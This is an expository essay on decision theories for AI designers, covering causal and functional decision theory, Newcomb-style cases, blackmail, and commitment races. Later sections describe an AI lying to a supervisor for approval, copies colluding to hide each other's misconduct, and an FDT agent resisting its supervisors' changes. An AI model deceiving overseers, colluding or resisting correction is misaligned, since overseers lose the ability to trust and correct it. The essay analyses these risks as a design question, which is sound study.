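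$1,000 × (1 − s) = $1,000 × s − $1

This gives s = 0.5005. Causal theorists disagree about what happens next. Joyce allows the agent to do either, while Arntzenius thinks the theory settles only what the agent should believe. Soares and Levinstein assume that the agent randomises with the same odds.

They reply that such an agent dies whatever it does, and almost half the time it pays $1 to flee first, although it knows that fleeing won't save it. The waste grows with the fare, since by the same equation an agent charged $500 would still flee a quarter of the time. An FDT agent stays and keeps its money, because it imagines Death following it wherever it goes.

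Ahmed makes the case harder for CDT by adding a coin. Fleeing is now free, and a merchant offers to sell the agent, for $1, a coin toss that Death can't foresee. The coin gives the agent an even chance of surviving, and without it the agent will certainly die. But the agent's probabilities for the two cities add up to 1, so under CDT going to at least one of them is worth $500 or more. Using the coin is worth only $499 after its $1 price, so a CDT agent doesn't buy it.

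In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) defends indifference to the coin when it is free. The agent is uncertain whether Death has already chosen the city it is heading for. If he has, the toss raises its chance of survival from 0 to 50 percent, and if he hasn't, the toss lowers it from 100 to 50. In the undergraduate dissertation *On Dicing with Death*, Lu objects that the story needs an explanation of how Death can foresee everything except a coin toss. For software, one explanation is that a predictor with a full copy of a program can run its pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same numbers from the same starting value, but can't copy the noise in a physical device. A program that won't pay a small price for such a device remains completely predictable.

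Soares and Levinstein also have a case that doesn't depend on how the agent deliberates. The agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets to talk to the gods. Its total payoffs are:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
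| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, going to either city pays more than climbing, so a CDT agent never climbs and ends up with nothing, while an FDT agent climbs and gets $500. This result holds for every standard version of CDT. It shouldn't trouble anyone who is already comfortable with two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because there too the CDT agent ends up poorer by refusing a dominated option.

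### Would a cautious causal agent do better?

The philosophers Jack Spencer and Ian Wells devised a case in which the agent has a safe option. It can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two opaque boxes, A and B. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater has put $100 in box B if he predicted that the agent would take A, and in box A if he predicted B. If he predicted the envelope, he put $50 in each box.

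The boxes always hold $100 between them, so their causal expected values add up to $100, and at least one box is worth $50 or more, whatever the agent believes. That is more than the envelope holds, so a CDT agent never takes the envelope, and against a perfect Frustrater it always opens an empty box. Deliberating longer doesn't help, because the more the agent leans towards the envelope, the better the boxes look.

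Solomon's solution is to make the agent risk-averse, using a formula from the philosopher Lara Buchak. The agent starts with an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight. In ordinary expected utility, the weight is the probability of doing at least that well. A risk-averse agent uses a smaller number, such as the square of that probability.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the Frustrater forecast the envelope and a 25 percent chance for each box. Box A then has a 75 percent chance of holding at least $50 and a 25 percent chance of holding $100, so it is worth

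$0 + 0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50 = $31.25

Box B is worth the same, and the agent prefers the $40. If the agent also deliberates until its leanings settle, and the Frustrater is right 90 percent of the time, the agent ends up about 85 percent likely to take the envelope.

Many philosophers think it is irrational to be averse to risk in utility, as opposed to money. Solomon is neutral about this, but he argues that if they are right, the urge to take the envelope is just another case of irrational caution and is no evidence against CDT.

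He acknowledges that risk aversion doesn't help in Death in Damascus, where the options are equally risky. A designer would also have to accept that the agent will be cautious everywhere, not just in these puzzles. With the squared weights, the agent would rather have $100 for certain than an even chance of $300, which it values at only $75.

### A seller who makes a profit

Newcomb's predictor gives money away, so few people would have a reason to set up the game. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a similar case in which the predictor makes a profit. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

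Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that she forecast a purchase of box 1 or box 2, and p₀ the probability that she forecast no purchase. A box is full unless she forecast that the buyer would take it:

P(box 1 is full) = p₀ + p₂

P(box 2 is full) = p₀ + p₁

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two sums add up to 1 + p₀. At least one of the boxes therefore has a probability of one half or more of being full. A CDT buyer can't affect yesterday's prediction, so it uses these probabilities as they stand. It values that box at $1.50 or more and expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying it.

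But the box it buys is full only if the seller was wrong. The average result is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT and FDT agents decline both boxes and lose nothing.

The CDT buyer correctly believes that at least one box contains money, because the seller never predicts that it will take both, but it usually picks an empty one. Repeated losses won't change its calculation unless it learns to outguess her. Once it has paid, it agrees with her that the box it chose is worth only 75 cents on average.

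The seller's predictions don't need to be nearly this accurate. If she is right 55 percent of the time and puts $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3, a CDT buyer still values one box at $1.05 or more, but the box it buys is worth 94.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the game to rock-paper-scissors, where most people are somewhat predictable. By October 2020, an online program that predicts human players' moves had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 percent more often than it lost.

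The seller can also turn the average loss into a certain one. She makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit itself in advance. On Monday, a CDT buyer knows that it will buy a box on Tuesday and, like an outsider, expects that purchase to lose $0.25. So it pays the $0.20, though it could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

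### Can a causal agent protect itself?

One defence is to make the buyer unpredictable. If it picks a box by a coin toss that the seller can't foresee, the seller is right only half the time and the buyer gains $0.50 on average. A deterministic program can't do this against a seller who has its source code, but a designer could add a physical source of randomness and tell the agent to use it whenever two boxes look equally good. CDT by itself doesn't require randomizing, since an indifferent agent may also break the tie alphabetically.

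A seller who can see whether the buyer randomises can respond by emptying both boxes if it does. Randomising then loses the buyer money, so a CDT buyer goes back to choosing predictably. The seller needs more access than in the original scheme, because she must watch the buyer decide and still be able to reach the money. A company that hosts somebody else's agent on its computers might have that access, but an ordinary trading partner probably wouldn't.

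Causal theorists have a better answer to the Monday offer. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, which discusses Ahmed's game of boxes and bets, Schwarz argues that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later choices as if they were someone else's. Two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone. By this reasoning, the buyer on Monday can't stop the buyer on Tuesday from making a bad purchase, so paying $0.20 is its best option.

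Oesterheld and Conitzer find this less convincing here than in Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent changes its mind because the predictor has made its prediction in the meantime. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. They do show that Tuesday's decision causes the trouble, since even an EDT agent would pay on Monday if it knew it would follow CDT the next day. Schwarz's argument also doesn't cover the simple offer, which involves only one decision.

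A designer might instead have the agent follow whatever plan CDT would have chosen at the start. This agent turns down the Monday offer, because planning to buy nothing is better than planning to pay $0.20. It still loses money in the simple offer, where there is no earlier decision to plan from. The start of a plan is also hard to define. Suppose the agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a Newcomb predictor examines it on Friday, and it faces the boxes on Saturday. If the plan starts on Thursday, the agent should take one box, but without the peppermint it would have no decision to plan from before the prediction and would take both.

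Oesterheld and Conitzer seem more hopeful about an agent that doesn't settle on a single set of probabilities. It might consider one set on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is, and judge each purchase by the set that makes that purchase look worse. It then declines to buy either box. In Newcomb's problem it still takes both boxes, because two-boxing is better under every set. Like Solomon's agent, it will be more pessimistic about other decisions too.

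Solomon doesn't apply risk aversion to this sale, but the calculation is short. If the agent weights outcomes by squared probability, buying a box that is full with probability p is worth −$1 + p² × $3, so the agent declines if p is below about 0.58. But it can't settle on declining. If it were sure to decline, and the seller's mistakes fell evenly on the other options, it should give each box an 87.5 percent chance of being full, which makes buying look attractive. Deliberation leaves it about 5 percent likely to decline. Moderate risk aversion barely helps, because the rest of the time the agent buys a box and loses 25 cents on average.

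Oesterheld and Conitzer call the simple offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. A committed causal theorist can accept the loss and still hold that CDT is correct. A designer has less reason to accept it, because anyone who learns how the agent decides can profit from offering it the boxes. She can reduce the danger by letting the agent randomize or by giving it pessimistic probabilities, but the agent then no longer follows plain CDT.

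### What the designer gets in return

CDT's main practical advantage is that it is easier to specify. Its calculation needs a causal diagram, the agent's probabilities and Pearl's rules for interventions. Researchers already use these tools to predict the effects of drugs and policies, and they can often check an arrow in a diagram by experiment. FDT has no comparable tools for working out what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this lack as FDT's main drawback relative to CDT, though they consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical.

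CDT's recommendations are also familiar. The essay *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* grants that economics and statistics take CDT as their standard of rational choice. It adds that narrow AI systems implicitly follow CDT if they compare options by their causal effects. A designer can therefore draw on considerable experience to predict what her agent will do.

A causal agent also resists some kinds of extortion. In XOR Blackmail, a case Soares and Levinstein use against EDT, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor writes to ask her for $1,000, explaining that it sends this letter only if the house is sound and she will pay, or if the house has termites and she won't. Paying is therefore excellent evidence that the house is sound, so an EDT agent pays. A CDT agent refuses, because paying has no effect on whether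 the house has termites. An FDT agent also refuses, so the case favours CDT over EDT but not over FDT.

CDT may have an advantage over FDT if a developer does not want her agents to cooperate with each other. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains that CDT cannot represent a correlation between another decision function and the agent's own unless one causally influences the other. Critics usually treat this limitation as a flaw, and it is why a causal agent defects against its twin.

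Suppose a designer runs two copies of an agent in isolation and asks each to report any misconduct by the other. Each copy gets a reward for reporting, but both would be better off if both kept quiet than if both reported. An FDT agent that knows the other copy reasons as it does may keep quiet, since it expects the other to make the same choice. A CDT agent treats the other's choice as fixed, so it reports and collects the reward.

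This protection is limited because CDT removes only the motive to cooperate that comes from resemblance. Two causal agents can still make ordinary bargains if they can exchange messages or expect to deal with each other again. If both want the same outcome and silence helps to bring it about, each has a causal reason to keep quiet.

### An agent that assumes it can't influence anyone

Some AI safety researchers have proposed going further in this direction with lonely causal decision theory (LCDT), a variant of CDT whose agent assumes that it can't influence other agents' decisions at all, even by ordinary causes. The agent starts from a causal diagram in which some nodes stand for agents' decisions. Before it evaluates an act, it cuts the links from the act to those decisions and leaves their probabilities unchanged. It then calculates as a CDT agent would.

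LCDT is meant to prevent deception. Suppose a supervisor asks an AI system whether its work is safe. A CDT agent that wants approval may lie, because lying could cause the supervisor to approve. An LCDT agent that thinks there is a 60 percent chance of approval will use that same figure whether it considers lying or telling the truth, so if deception takes any effort, the agent has a reason not to deceive. Researchers hoped that such a system could still do useful work, for instance by simulating how careful people would answer a question.

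Critics object that the agent has a false model of the world. Its acts do influence other agents, and a capable system will have plenty of evidence of this. Critics compare assuming no such influence to building in the belief that 2 + 2 = 5, which a system that pursues its goals intelligently would soon discard. Defenders reply that the cut links describe what the agent wants, not what it believes, so learning more facts wouldn't change them. On this reading, the agent cares about getting results, but not if it gets them through other agents' decisions, much as a person may want to do good but refuse to do it by certain means.

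Even so, the agent will behave as if the false assumption were true. It would see no point in paying a shopkeeper, because it would believe that paying doesn't affect whether she hands over the goods. It may also have trouble with multi-step plans. If it treats its own later decisions as another agent's, it can't prepare for them, and if it doesn't, it needs a special exception for itself.

The designer would also have to tell the system what an agent is. A person can be described as an agent or as a collection of molecules, and a system that modelled people as molecules would find no links to cut. The system might also learn to change people's surroundings in ways that mislead them, without representing this as an influence on their decisions. Nobody has shown how to train an agent to follow LCDT, or how to keep it following LCDT as training continues.

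## What do designers accept if they build a functional agent?

The rule that makes a functional decision theory (FDT) agent take one box in Newcomb's problem can also make it leave money it can plainly see, accept ruin rather than pay a blackmailer a dollar and, in one well-known example, burn to death to save $100. The agent does these things because it judges a choice by how that choice would turn out across all the situations it might have been in, including those it knows it isn't in. Such agents can do very well on average, but they may bargain badly with each other, because each gains from being the first to hold firm.

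### Leaving money in plain sight

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time puts $1 million in the large box only if she predicts that the agent will see the money and take only that box. A functional agent that sees the million therefore leaves the $1,000 in the other box. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking the $1,000 as well, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people agree.

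Part of their defence is that CDT and EDT agents, given advance notice, would bind themselves to leave the $1,000. If it is rational to bind yourself to leave the money, they argue, it is also rational to leave it when you haven't bound yourself.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes what functional decision theory requires of an agent in Newcomb's problem. An agent that has never made a commitment faces the boxes, realises that it would have liked to commit to taking only one, and acts as if it had. A causal theorist can reject that step, because only a commitment made before the prediction can affect whether the box is filled.

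Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a causal theorist would be glad to hear that his daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. The philosopher William MacAskill replies in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that this depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she followed something else. If the predictors were all long dead, and he could see into her boxes but she couldn't, he would hope she followed CDT. A designer is in much the same position as this parent, and has to ask who will read the agent's code, when, and what they will do about it.

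A designer who only wants copies of her agent to cooperate may not need all of FDT. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* treats FDT as a combination of two ideas: a wider notion of what depends on a choice, and updatelessness, which means judging choices by the agent's earlier probabilities. Without updatelessness, the agent would take the visible $1,000 too. But updatelessness makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, where neither player sees anything before choosing, so the designer can get cooperation there without building an agent that gives up the $1,000.

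A small change to the predictor's rule makes the drawback of updatelessness more obvious. Suppose she fills the large box only if she forecasts that the agent would take it alone on seeing it *empty*. An agent that would do this finds the box full 99 percent of the time and can then safely take both boxes, so its expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing the large one empty can expect only $11,000. FDT therefore recommends the first policy, even though one time in a hundred the agent will see that the large box is empty and still take it alone, giving up the $1,000 in the other box.

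### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known example has the same structure but much higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box visibly holds a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago forecast the agent's choice by simulating the agent. She put the bomb in the left box if and only if she forecast that the agent would take the right one, and she left a note saying that this was her forecast. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is alone in the universe, and nobody will ever predict its choices again.

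CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. An FDT agent compares policies. If V is the value of its life in dollars, the expected costs are:

Always go left: 10⁻²⁴ × V

Always go right: $100

An agent whose policy is to go left meets a bomb only if the predictor has made a mistake. Going left therefore has a lower expected cost unless the agent values its life at more than $10²⁶. FDT recommends taking the left box even when the agent can see the bomb in it.

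MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the one with the highest utility. He thinks any decision theory should respect this principle, and he considers FDT's advice here much less plausible than the worst advice of CDT or EDT.

In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, part of a 2023 debate between two LessWrong writers, Heighn replies that the agent makes this decision twice, first in the predictor's simulation and then in front of the boxes. If Guaranteed Payoffs applies at all, it should apply the first time, when going left almost guarantees that the agent lives without paying the $100. Abram Demski, in a comment on MacAskill's essay, adds that a decision problem should come with a way of predictably putting agents into it, and he would score an agent on that whole process. Out of a trillion trillion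 agents that would go left, about one burns and the rest keep their $100.

MacAskill objects that deciding by earlier probabilities seems to mean ignoring what one has learned. Suppose an agent expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tried both and prefers hummus. If it relied on its old beliefs, it would apparently have to order avocado. Demski answers that an updateless agent compares plans, and "eat whichever I turn out to like" is better than "always eat avocado" even by the old probabilities. The agent can use new information as freely as anyone else, and its behaviour becomes strange only when a forecast of how it would respond to seeing something affects whether it sees it.

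Critics reply that the agent can see the bomb, so it knows which case it is in, and the trillion trillion lucky agents are only possibilities. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing follows once we assume that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure. But MacAskill's example already grants this assumption, since the predictor ran a simulation. He denies that it matters after the agent has seen the result.

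Bomb is also harder to accept than Parfit's hitchhiker, where a traveller who is safe in the city pays the driver who rescued him. The hitchhiker has already benefited from being someone who pays, whereas the agent in Bomb burns because it did not get the benefit of its policy.

A commenter on MacAskill's essay asks what the simulated agent saw in the left box. The problem doesn't specify this, and FDT's recommendation depends on it. If the simulated agent saw an empty box, it went left, so a real agent that sees a bomb knows the predictor made a mistake. The best policy is then to go left if the box is empty and right if it holds a bomb, so an updateless agent pays the $100. It goes left and burns only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

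No real predictor is nearly this accurate, and an agent that found such a note should think it far more likely that the note was false. If the predictor errs once in a hundred cases, an FDT agent goes left only if the bomb would cost it less than about $10,000, since 0.01 × $10,000 = $100. An agent that values its life at $10 million therefore pays the $100. But an FDT agent would set off a firecracker that does $9,000 of damage to avoid the $100 charge, and a designer is more likely to meet a case like this.

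### Blackmail

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz published the objections he had raised as a referee of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. In one of his cases, a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 from someone who has done something that would ruin him if it came out. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. The victim is certain that he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't build a reputation.

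FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers of this kind almost never threaten people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this advice insane, because the victim is already being blackmailed and can't now choose not to be. He also points out that the argument for refusing relies almost entirely on scenarios in which nobody makes a demand, so there is nothing to refuse. Still, he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

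Heighn gives a similar case with numbers, in which the blackmailer has a one in a googol (10⁻¹⁰⁰) chance of mistakenly threatening someone who would refuse to pay. If exposure costs $1,000,000, a policy of refusing has an expected cost of almost nothing, while a policy of paying costs $1. But this comparison holds only if the blackmailer spares refusers because he predicts that they will refuse. If he threatens everybody and refusers are just rare, refusing prevents nothing and FDT recommends paying.

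An FDT agent also pays if the blackmailer is only fairly good at prediction. Suppose he threatens 99 percent of the people who would pay and 1 percent of those who wouldn't:

Pay: 0.99 × $1 = $0.99

Refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

The FDT agent pays the dollar, and would refuse only if the demand exceeded about $10,100. Yudkowsky and Soares list resistance to extortion among FDT's benefits, but building in FDT won't give designers an agent that never pays.

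Whether FDT agents do better overall depends on how one measures success. Among people facing the blackmailer, those who follow CDT do far better. Over a lifetime, FDT agents may do better because they face him less often. A reader of Schwarz's post objected that a perfect predictor would never threaten an FDT agent, so the cases where CDT wins are impossible. Schwarz replied that he had fallible predictors in mind. He thinks a better test of a theory is how it does across a wide range of decision problems, however they came about, though he can't prove this either.

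How the problems arise matters a great deal to a designer, because her design helps determine which ones her agent will face. Schwarz accepts that she should take these effects into account, but adds that she might then do better to build a CDT agent with a vengeful streak, since it would no longer prefer to give in.

### Procreation

In Schwarz's other case, a man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that a child would make his life miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having a child, his father would probably not have had him, and he prefers even a miserable existence to none.

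Suppose a miserable life is worth 10, a happy one 100 and never existing 0, and that there is a 95 percent chance that his father did what FDT recommends. An FDT agent then compares:

FDT recommends having a child: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

FDT recommends not having one: 0.05 × 100 = 5

The son who follows FDT therefore has the child and is miserable, although he already exists and could have had a life worth 100 without it. Schwarz argues that FDT considers more than the effects of the agent's own disposition, because the son's character had no influence on whether his father had children.

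Heighn calls the case unfair because it specifies that the father follows FDT. One could as easily give everyone a father who follows CDT, and then CDT agents would never be born. In Heighn's fair version, each son follows the same theory as his father, so FDT families continue but are miserable, while CDT families die out. The reader who objected to Blackmail noticed a problem even with this version. The first ancestor had no such father, so he had no reason to make himself miserable.

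Omnizoid (2023) replies in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that the FDT son could do better by following CDT and staying childless. Heighn answers that the son could choose only whether to have a child, not whether to follow CDT.

Designers can't decide whether Procreation is a fair test until they decide which outcomes depend on the son's choice. On a causal account, the same act has the same result for every son, since any son who has a child is miserable and any son who doesn't is happy. On FDT's account, the result depends on which theory the son follows, because a childless FDT son would probably never have existed, while a childless CDT son would be fine. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in all fair problems. Schwarz objects that no neutral standard picks out a class of fair problems in which this is true, and Procreation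 supports his objection.

Each release of a program might have to decide whether to spend its resources on building the next release, even though doing so would not advance its own goals. A release that follows FDT and values having existed may build its successor because its predecessor faced the same choice. A designer would welcome this if they want the line of programs to continue, but not if they are building only a single program.

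### Which agent to be, or what to do

Omnizoid grants that FDT may be a good account of what kind of agent to be, but denies that it correctly describes what is wise to do. In one case, someone is very likely to create people who will cut off their own legs once they exist, which benefits nobody. Under FDT, these people should cut off their legs, since people who would do so are more likely to exist. Omnizoid accepts that such people do better on average but, like defenders of two-boxing, says this only shows that being irrational is sometimes beneficial.

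Heighn claims in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* that it is wise to do something in a given situation exactly when you should be an agent that does it there, so these are not two separate questions. Omnizoid's closing post, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, also treats this as the core of their disagreement.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) makes the leg example more precise. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9 percent of the time wakes you only if she forecasts that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your leg for no benefit. You wake up. Thirty years later, FDT recommends cutting off the leg, though nothing you do then can make it more likely that you woke. The essay maintains that decision theories are about rationality, not how to program an AI.

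A designer can accept that last remark and still build an agent that will cut off its leg, if the predictor has yet to examine it and waking is worth far more than a leg. One of Omnizoid's readers similarly suggests dropping the word "rational" and asking what real-world effects one wants. But another warns against concluding from a few examples that FDT is the best policy in general. The best policy depends on how the world detects and responds to the agent's policy, and small changes in those assumptions could favour quite different policies. This reader would build FDT reasoning into an AI only in specific cases, such as when many copies of it are likely to interact.

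An updateless agent also needs goals that stay fixed whatever it observes. Suppose someone copies an agent, and one copy must choose between one scoop of ice cream for itself and two scoops for the other. Before the copying, a selfish agent prefers that the choosing copy give the other one two scoops. Afterwards, the choosing copy prefers the one scoop for itself. Wei Dai, commenting on the debate, says that updateless theories are incompatible with goals that shift in this way. The agent may still value some copies more than others, but the designer has to specify how much each copy counts before the agent knows which one it will be, rather than just telling it to look after "itself".

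Heighn and Omnizoid also disagree about what FDT recommends. MacAskill imagines a physical trait that makes people likely to take one box. If the trait itself also leads to money being in the box, FDT recommends taking both boxes. If another agent looks for the trait and then fills the box, MacAskill assumes FDT recommends taking one, and he finds it implausible that so small a difference should matter. Heighn says MacAskill misreads the theory, because nothing here computes the person's decision. Omnizoid replies that the agent's report does depend on whether the person will take one box. If two people who have studied FDT can't agree on its advice here, a designer can't be confident about what she is installing. MacAskill thinks there is a more basic problem, which is that no fact settles which algorithm a physical system is running.

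### Commitment races

The predictors in these examples follow a fixed rule. An advanced agent may instead deal with others that are choosing their own policies by looking at its policy. Suppose two agents want the same resource, and each can yield or hold firm. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

| | B yields | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 5, 5 | 1, 9 |
| A holds firm | 9, 1 | −100, −100 |

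Game theorists call this Chicken. If B learns that A will hold firm whatever happens, B's best reply is to yield, and A gets 9. But if A learns first that B will hold firm, A yields and gets 1. So each gains by committing before it takes account of the other's commitment, but if both do so, each loses 100.

AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger in a 2019 post, *The Commitment Races problem*. He argues that agents caring only about consequences will threaten anyone who might give in, and will themselves give in to credible threats. They therefore want to commit as soon as possible, but commitments made too soon can be disastrous. He worries that people who build a very capable AI and let it modify itself may start such a race.

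An agent is "second" if it learns of the other's commitment while it is still willing to adjust, regardless of clock time. This makes thinking risky, because the longer an agent studies its rival, the more likely it is to discover a commitment that it will then want to accommodate. It may do better to commit before thinking, while it knows very little about who else exists or what they want.

An updateless agent in effect makes many commitments at once, based on its earliest beliefs. If it thinks there is a 97 percent chance that its rival will yield, holding firm is worth 0.97 × 9 − 0.03 × 100 = 5.73, and yielding is worth 0.97 × 5 + 0.03 × 1 = 4.88, so it commits to holding firm. If its rival started with the same belief about it, both hold firm even after learning they were wrong, and each loses 100.

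Two FDT agents that know they reason alike avoid this for the same reason they cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma, so both yield and each gets 5. The danger is greater between agents from different developers, whose reasoning isn't similar enough for one agent's choice to determine the other's. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself has the same reason to commit early. One that can't rewrite itself doesn't commit early, but it yields to an agent that does.

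Yudkowsky's remedy is the rule from the ultimatum game, under which an agent rejects unfair offers just often enough to make greed unprofitable. A greedy rival gains nothing by committing earlier, because the agent's response depends on the size of the demand, not its timing. The rule also lets agents with slightly different ideas of fairness make most of their deals. When two agents are splitting $10, one that thinks $5 is fair accepts $4.50 about 91 percent of the time, so they lose about a tenth of their deals instead of all of them. But agents whose ideas of fairness are far apart lose many more, and nobody has shown that independently built agents would have similar ideas.

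Other researchers have suggested that updateless agents should be "open-minded". When an open-minded agent becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, it revises its starting probabilities and chooses its policy again. This would undo some foolish early commitments. But a rival that knows the agent will reconsider has a reason to commit first and then make sure the agent hears about it.

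Another proposal, surrogate goals, is meant to limit the damage. The designer gives her agent an additional, harmless goal, such as preventing anyone from destroying a particular worthless object. If blackmailers then threaten the object and carry out the threat, she loses almost nothing. But the agent has to respond to threats against the object just as it would to threats against what she really values, or blackmailers will go back to threatening that.

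This argument is still theoretical. It depends on agents being able to read or predict each other well and make firm commitments, and it is weaker if they can talk before they commit. But designers can't wait for the first real example, because a race between powerful systems might cause harm before anyone could correct them.

### What overseers would see

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an FDT agent will sometimes choose an action that means "achieving low utility in the world corresponding to her actual observations". The agent's supervisors live in that same world, and they will usually judge the agent by what happens there.

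Suppose an FDT agent runs a company's servers, and an intruder threatens to destroy a database worth $1,000,000 unless the agent pays $20,000. The agent believes that intruders like this one threaten 99 percent of the systems that would pay and 1 percent of those that wouldn't. A policy of paying has an expected cost of $19,800, compared with $10,000 for a policy of refusing, so the agent refuses and the intruder destroys the database. The logs record a $1,000,000 loss that $20,000 would have prevented, but not the intruders who stayed away. A supervisor reading the logs can't easily tell whether the agent reasoned correctly, overestimated how well the intruder could predict its choice, malfunctioned or wanted the database destroyed.

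If a designer penalises the agent for refusing to pay an intruder, she teaches it to pay, and later intruders may find that out. If she doesn't, she excuses a real loss on the grounds that refusing to pay deterred other attacks, and she may have only the agent's own estimate of how many.

The supervisors may also apply the pressure themselves. Suppose they want to make a change that conflicts with the agent's goals, resistance would hurt both sides, and they will go ahead only if they expect the agent to cooperate. To the agent, this looks like Blackmail. If the supervisors can predict the agent well enough, FDT recommends a policy of resisting, and the agent will follow that policy even if they wrongly expect cooperation and go ahead. A CDT agent with no later dealings to consider would give in at that point, because resisting would only make things worse for it. The supervisors can remove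 the FDT agent's incentive to resist by making it clear that they will go ahead whether or not they expect resistance. A policy of resisting would then no longer deter them, so FDT would recommend cooperating too.

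## Can functional decision theory be written as a program?

Nobody has yet written functional decision theory (FDT) as a program that works on any problem it is given. A programmer can write an FDT agent for Newcomb's problem, or for any other case where she can draw the diagram of what depends on the agent's decision, but she has no general rule for producing the diagram. The agent has to work out what would follow if a fixed function returned a value that it doesn't return, and neither logic nor probability theory has a standard method for that. Causal decision theory (CDT) also needs somebody to supply a model, but scientists know much more about how to build causal models.

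### Reasoning from something impossible

An FDT agent that takes one box has to consider what would happen if its decision function returned "two boxes", which is as impossible as a sum having a different answer. This requires a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would be true if a fixed computation had given a different output.

Ordinary counterfactuals, such as "if I had struck the match, it would have lit", describe situations that could have happened. Philosophers call a counterfactual that starts from an impossibility a counterpossible. On the best-known theory of counterfactuals, which Stalnaker and Lewis developed, every counterpossible is trivially true. If a function can't return "two boxes", then "if it returned 'two boxes', I would get a billion dollars" and "if it returned 'two boxes', I would get nothing" are both true, so an agent can't use them to choose. In *Counterpossibles,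 Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek treats this as a separate problem from FDT's counterintuitive advice, and notes that FDT's proponents admit they have no satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

Yudkowsky and Soares first write their formula with an operator called "true". It would take a logical sentence and adjust the agent's probabilities to a scenario in which that sentence holds. The agent should be able to use it to work out, for example, how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define this operator, so the published formula uses Pearl's "do" instead, together with a diagram that somebody gives the agent. They describe working out such diagrams from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and they aren't sure that Pearl's framework is suited to it.

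The agent could instead ask what would happen if it used a different decision function, which is at least possible, but in Newcomb's problem this leads to one-boxing only if the impossibility returns. The predictor modelled the function the agent actually has. If the agent imagines replacing that function while the predictor's model stays the same, the prediction also stays the same, and the agent takes both boxes. To get the one-boxing answer, it must imagine that every model of its actual function gives the replacement's output, which is impossible.

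Yudkowsky and Soares are fairly hopeful that functional decision theory (FDT) can be written as a program, because mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved claims that may turn out to be contradictions. An FDT agent also needs only a narrow range of logical counterfactuals, mostly about how other people's predictions would change. But a mathematician who explores what follows if the twin prime conjecture is false doesn't know whether it is false. A program that can read its own code may be able to prove what it won't do, and then its reasoning can go badly wrong.

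### The five-and-ten problem

The simplest example has no predictor in it. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Its programmer gives it a full description of the situation, including its own code, and has it decide by proof. It searches, up to some very large limit, for proofs of sentences of this form:

"If the agent takes $5, it gets x, and if the agent takes $10, it gets y."

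If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This looks safe, since $10 is more than $5. But consider the following sentence, S:

"If the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes $10, it gets $0."

1. Suppose the search finds a proof of S. Since $5 is more than $0, the agent takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
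3. It doesn't take the $10. In ordinary logic, an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. So if the agent can prove S, then S is true.
5. The agent's proof system can follow steps 1 to 4, because it has the agent's code. It can therefore prove the sentence "if S is provable, then S is true".
6. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, the system can then prove S itself.
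7. The search finds that proof, and the agent takes the $5.

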